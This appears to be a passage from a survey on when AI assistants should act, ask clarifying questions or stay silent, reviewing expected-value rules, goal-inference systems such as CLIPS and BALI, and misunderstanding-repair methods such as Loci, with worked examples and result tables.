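An assistant deciding whether to ask a question before it acts should weigh how sure it has reason to be, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much the question would bother the user. Several of the tested remedies aim to improve this decision. Others improve the guess itself, or correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

### When to act, ask or stay silent

Eric Horvitz, who had worked on Lumière, published a rule for this choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He applied it in LookOut, a program that read the emails a person opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule something. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the person wanted this, or do nothing. The rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible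 outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Take the employee who copied client files, and suppose the assistant could help with a laptop backup. Correct help gains 1, wrong help costs 3 and a question costs 0.2. If the assistant asks, it helps only when the employee confirms the guess. With p as the probability that the employee is making a backup, the options are worth:

- Act: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
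- Ask: p − 0.2
- Do nothing: 0

Asking is best when p lies between 0.20 and about 0.93.

| What the assistant knows | Probability of backup | Act | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee copied the files | 31% | −1.75 | 0.11 | 0 |
| A replacement laptop is also on order | 88% | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0 |

Carberry's thresholds would also hold the assistant back in both cases, and this calculation gives a way to choose such thresholds. The question is worth slightly more at 88% than at 31%, so an assistant that asks only when it is very unsure would skip the more valuable question. At 31% the assistant would otherwise do nothing, and asking adds 0.11. At 88% it would otherwise act, and asking adds 0.16 by preventing some serious mistakes.

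Acting beats asking only if the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from being wrong, is less than the loss from asking. An overconfident assistant underestimates that chance, so it can act when it should ask. Suppose the evidence supports 88% confidence in an explanation but the assistant calculates 97%. It will value acting at 0.88 and asking at 0.77, so it will act, and lose 0.16 on average compared with asking. If it calculates 97% when the evidence supports only 31%, perhaps because it once saved a guess as a fact, it will expect to gain 0.88 but lose 1.75 on average.

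If the assistant's list of explanations leaves out the true one, for example that the files are a backup, the assistant gives that explanation a probability of zero and never asks about it. An open question, such as "What are these files for?", doesn't depend on the list, but it takes the person more effort to answer and can sound like an accusation.

The calculation also assumes that people answer accurately. At 31%, asking becomes worse than doing nothing if more than about 5% of the employees who are not making a backup say yes anyway. The share could easily be higher than that if people click through the prompt without reading it. At 88%, asking stays better than acting until about 45% of the employees who are not making a backup say yes.

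Designers can also make wrong guesses less harmful. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. If nobody answered its question, it showed an apology and disappeared. In the files example, an assistant could prepare a backup that the employee can discard with one click. If that lowers the harm of wrong help from 3 to 0.5, acting becomes the best option when the guess is more than 60% likely to be right, so the assistant needn't ask at 88%.

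LookOut's users could set the values or the thresholds themselves. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before they wanted the calendar. The rule's arithmetic is sound, but he didn't compare people working with and without LookOut, so his paper doesn't show how much the rule helped them.

### Language models that weigh their questions

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models apply a version of the rule. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers, updates the probabilities for each answer, and calculates how much asking would improve its final choice on average. It asks the most valuable question if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise it acts.

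The tests included two guessing games. In one, the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct answer earned 1 point. In the other, it had to pick one of 15 diseases from a real patient's messages, and a correct answer earned 10 points. The rival methods either asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The table gives combined scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash, after subtracting the penalty for asking questions.

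| Cost of each question | Best rival, with its best setting | Act-or-ask rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

The rule did well when the penalty for asking a question was small, even though the researchers had tuned the competing methods separately for each penalty. But at a penalty of 0.20, the model would have done better by never asking. This should rarely happen if the model's probabilities and predicted answers are right, because the rule allows a question only when its estimated value exceeds the penalty. Unless the model was unlucky, it overestimated the value of its questions. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities less reliable for diseases than for animals, and the stakes in the disease game were ten times as high, so errors there did more damage.

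Across all the tests, which also covered flight recommendations and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions. It reduces premature commitment, but users have to answer more questions. The researchers chose the numerical penalty for asking a question. They also supplied the questions, so the model didn't have to think of a good one. Both models date from 2025.

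### Asking about hidden goals

Users often have several goals and mention only some of them. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot immediately pays from the current account and causes an overdraft. It achieves the stated goal, but the user had two other goals they hadn't mentioned.

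The study used 500 problems from five artificial worlds that planning researchers often use. In each problem, the user wants between two and six conditions to hold at the end, such as block 5 being on block 1. The robot knows only some of these conditions, typically about half. The user also has false beliefs about the starting situation. A language model receives the real situation, the situation as the user imagines it, the conditions the robot knows, and the plan the user expects the robot to follow, and must list all the conditions the user wants. The plan can help because it may contain steps that the known conditions don't require.

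No model asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence that models tend not to ask, because the prompt told them to give a final answer. The best result came from Qwen3.5-27B in Rovers, a world where vehicles take and transmit pictures. It found 88% of all the conditions, counting those the prompt had supplied, and 75% of the hidden ones. It gave the exact full list in only 52% of cases.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions, had a DeepSeek model answer them as the user, and then asked the models for the list again. The table shows the percentage of problems in which the model's list was exactly right, without and with questions, for two wordings of the prompt.

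| World | Gemma, wording 1 | Gemma, wording 2 | Qwen, wording 1 | Qwen, wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 13 → 42 | 11 → 47 | 19 → 27 | 18 → 28 |
| Childsnack | 20 → 18 | 17 → 22 | 24 → 13 | 20 → 11 |
| Driverlog | 31 → 32 | 16 → 30 | 39 → 31 | 33 → 36 |
| Rovers | 22 → 21 | 13 → 25 | 52 → 37 | 43 → 32 |
| Satellite | 4 → 8 | 1 → 10 | 12 → 11 | 1 → 11 |

A third model, Mistral-Small-24B, finished enough problems for a comparison only in Blocks World. It improved from 3% to 7% with the first wording and from 3% to 15% with the second.

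Questions helped Gemma a lot in Blocks World and less elsewhere. With the first wording, they lowered Qwen's average across the five worlds from 29% to 24%. Although both models missed fewer goals, they more often added goals the user didn't have (over-inference), which partly explains the drop. The share of lists with at least one such goal rose from 11% to more than a third for Qwen and from 17% to 33% for Gemma.

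The simulated user, DeepSeek, probably caused part of this. It sometimes gave false answers, for instance that the user had no goals beyond those already listed. It also had the user's goals but not the plan, and more than 80% of Qwen's questions were about how the two related. DeepSeek therefore answered many of them without the relevant information, which may explain why Qwen gained so little. Real users know their own plans, so they might give more useful answers. But DeepSeek sometimes listed every goal, which real users often can't do, as some of Tempo's users found when they tried to correct a goal.

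Asking the user is the most direct remedy in this section for a missing hypothesis, because the user can name a goal that the assistant never considered. But the penalty for asking can be large. Gemma asked about two questions per problem, Qwen four and Mistral six. At the earlier penalty of 0.2 per question, Qwen's four would subtract 0.8, most of the value of helping correctly.

### Combining instructions with actions

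An assistant that makes better use of what it has already seen may not need to ask. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), a person in a puzzle game asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys. The assistant can infer which one they mean because they have been walking towards a particular gem, and only one of the keys helps them reach it.

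The paper's system, CLIPS, extends the inverse planning of Baker and colleagues to include speech. It works as follows:

1. It lists the possible goals and gives them equal probabilities.
2. For each goal, it works out a joint plan, meaning what the person and the assistant should each do.
3. When the person acts, it multiplies each goal's probability by how likely that action is under the goal's plan. It again assumes that people usually, but not always, choose cheaper actions.
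4. When the person speaks, it multiplies again by how likely those words are under the plan. It assumes that people mention a few important steps, and uses a language model to estimate how they would phrase them.
5. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

The last step lets CLIPS help before it has identified the person's goal. Suppose the person asks it to unlock "the red door", but there are two red doors, and the person is equally likely to want a blue gem or a green one. Through the first door, it takes another 4 steps to reach the blue gem and 12 to reach the green one, for an average of 8. Through the second, it takes 5 steps to reach either gem. CLIPS would open the second door, which is at most one step longer than the best route, whichever gem the person wants.

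CLIPS also avoids treating its own actions as evidence, the mistake Goldman and colleagues addressed in 1999. An assistant that made this mistake could conclude, from having done nothing so far, that the person must want something that needs no help.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems from the gem game, with four possible goals, and asked 100 people to judge the same problems. Precision here means the share of the help chosen by CLIPS, or by the people, that was right.

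| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision in choosing how to help |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS using only the instruction | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| CLIPS using only the actions | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 |

GPT-4V, a language model that could read images, did little better than the 0.25 it would get by treating all four goals as equally likely. The comparison favoured CLIPS, which had an exact description of the game, while GPT-4V had only a single picture and written rules. GPT-4V is also long out of date. Comparing CLIPS with its two reduced versions is more informative, because all three had the same description and differed only in the evidence they used. In a household simulator, the full version gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the version that used only the instruction and 0.25 for the one that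 used only the actions.

CLIPS guards against premature commitment without asking the user anything. In the gem game, the reduced versions took 26% and 68% more steps than the full version to reach the person's goal. Most of the extra work falls to designers, who have to describe the world and list every goal in advance, and CLIPS can't consider a goal they left out. It also assumes that the person is planning with the assistant's help in mind, which wasn't true of the employee who copied files on a Friday.

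Later systems have tried to do without a fixed list of possible goals. According to *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) proposes goals as it goes along and then checks them against the person's actions. In the 2025 paper's own system, BALI, a language model suggests goals based on what a person says and does in the kitchen, and adds or drops goals as cooking continues. If the person asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils water, the robot may fetch pasta, then ask whether they want red or white sauce.

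BALI chooses the question whose answer should reduce entropy the most, much as the General Diagnostic Engine chooses measurements. It asks when entropy, as a share of its maximum, exceeds the current penalty for interrupting. That penalty is high just after a question and then falls, which prevents a string of interruptions. In the copied-files example, entropy is about 90% of its maximum on Friday and 35% after the laptop order. BALI would therefore ask much more readily on Friday, although the later question is slightly more valuable under Horvitz's rule. BALI's measure ignores how much harm a mistake would do, an omission that matters more for client files than for pasta sauce.

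Ghose and colleagues report that BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than versions that used only speech or only actions. It can recover a missing goal if the language model generates it, but the user must occasionally answer a question.

### Noticing a misunderstanding

Some wrong guesses will get through any of these methods. McRoy and Hirst (1995), in *The Repair of Speech Act Misunderstandings by Abductive Inference*, explain why they are hard to notice. To someone who has misunderstood, their interpretation seems complete and correct, so they have no reason to check it until the conversation takes an odd turn.

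In their main example, taken from a real conversation, a mother asks Russ whether he knows who is going to a meeting. Russ thinks she is about to tell him, so he asks, "Who?" She says she doesn't know. Russ realises that her first remark was a real question, says "Oh", and names the people who will probably be there.

McRoy and Hirst wrote a program that can follow this reasoning. It interprets a remark by looking for assumptions that would explain why the speaker made it. It also uses what each kind of remark commits the speaker to. People who announce that they have news imply that they know it, so the mother's "I don't know" contradicts Russ's first interpretation. The program then tries the assumption, normally ranked low, that it mistook a question for an announcement, and this explains both of the mother's remarks. Because the program stores the conversation as a tree with a branch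 for each interpretation, it can go back to the question and answer it.

This remedy addresses failure to revise, and takes the user almost no effort when the listener notices the problem, as Russ did. The researchers demonstrated it by having two copies of the program talk to each other, and did not try it with users. It handles only mistakes about what kind of remark somebody made, and works from a short hand-written list of kinds. It also needs a conflict it can recognise. The developer who got infinite scrolling and then asked how to reach the next page gave a similar clue, but their question didn't flatly contradict the agent's interpretation.

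When the listener doesn't notice a misunderstanding, the speaker has to correct it, and may not succeed. McRoy and Hirst (1993) discuss a man who asks his wife whether she knows where the newspaper is. She offers to get it. He tells her that he only wants to know where it is and will get it himself, but she insists on going. If he had just thanked her, nothing in the conversation would have shown that she had misunderstood.

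Speakers don't always make a correction obvious. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes DIALOGOS, a spoken dialogue system whose Italian users very often corrected it by repeating themselves more loudly, without saying "no". A system that waited for an explicit objection would have missed these corrections, so the designers argued that it should treat an unexpected repetition as a correction. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that people generally prefer whoever caused the trouble to fix it, and finds language models unreliable at such repairs.

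### Finding the turn that went wrong

When a user rejects a proposal, the assistant learns that something is wrong but often not what. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method for working out which earlier interpretation caused the failure. Suppose a user who wants a flight says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant wrongly notes that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. It also notes, correctly, that the flight must be direct and cost less than $300. It proposes the only flight that fits all three notes, and the user rejects it.

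Five flights remain. Three conflict only with the note about time, one only with the note about price, and one with both the price note and the direct-flight note. Loci treats each flight in turn as the one the user might want and identifies which notes would then have to be wrong. If each note is 90% reliable, we can multiply a flight's weight by 0.9 for every note it fits and by 0.1 for every note it conflicts with.

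| Flights | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Three that conflict with time | 0.081 | 0.243 |
| One that conflicts with price | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| One that conflicts with price and direct | 0.009 | 0.009 |

A note's score is the share of the total weight that belongs to flights it excludes. The note about time scores 73%, the note about price 27% and the note about direct flights 3%. The scores add up to more than 100% because two notes can be wrong at once.

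Loci then checks the highest-scoring note. If the score is very high, it deletes the note without asking. If the score is moderate, it asks the user to confirm the note, and if the score is low, it leaves the notes alone. Here the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing applies to the assistant's own records. Tempo's users did the same job by hand when they removed the activity behind a wrong goal. Rewriting the whole request, as Liu and colleagues did, is less selective because it discards all of the assistant's earlier answers.

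The main tests used a game of twenty questions. In one version, the researchers inserted errors into the assistant's notes. In the other, Llama 3.1 8B played both the assistant and the user, and made its own errors. The table gives the average number of further questions, checks and wrong guesses before the assistant found the answer.

| Method of recovery | Inserted errors | The model's own errors |
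|---|---|---|
| Start again | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| Check the latest note first | 13.8 | 20.2 |
| Loci, always checking with the user | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Loci, always deleting | 30.2 | 11.1 |
| Loci, choosing by score | 10.0 | 8.1 |

Starting again needed the most interactions in both versions because it throws away everything the user has said. Always deleting did badly with inserted errors, probably because it removed too many correct notes. But in a test with realistic requests for hotels and similar services, always deleting needed fewer interactions than choosing by score, because one specific question could recover a lost detail. Loci averaged 2.6 interactions there when it chose by score, compared with 3.2 for starting again, a much smaller advantage than in the game.

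The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 8B to find its own mistakes. Using Loci's scores instead reduced the effort needed to recover by 41% on average. The researchers suggest that the misinterpretations that caused a failure may also distort the model's diagnosis of it. That is plausible, but the model is small and dates from 2024, so a stronger one might diagnose itself better.

Loci addresses failure to revise, but it makes users confirm things they have already said. It assumes that they reject wrong proposals, answer the checks correctly and don't change their minds. It also assumes that what they want is among the candidates. Suppose that, in the flight example, all three notes had been right and the user rejected the flight because they had decided to take the train. With the same five flights remaining, Loci would give the same scores and prompt the user to confirm the departure time.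 With a lower threshold for deletion, it would delete a correct note.
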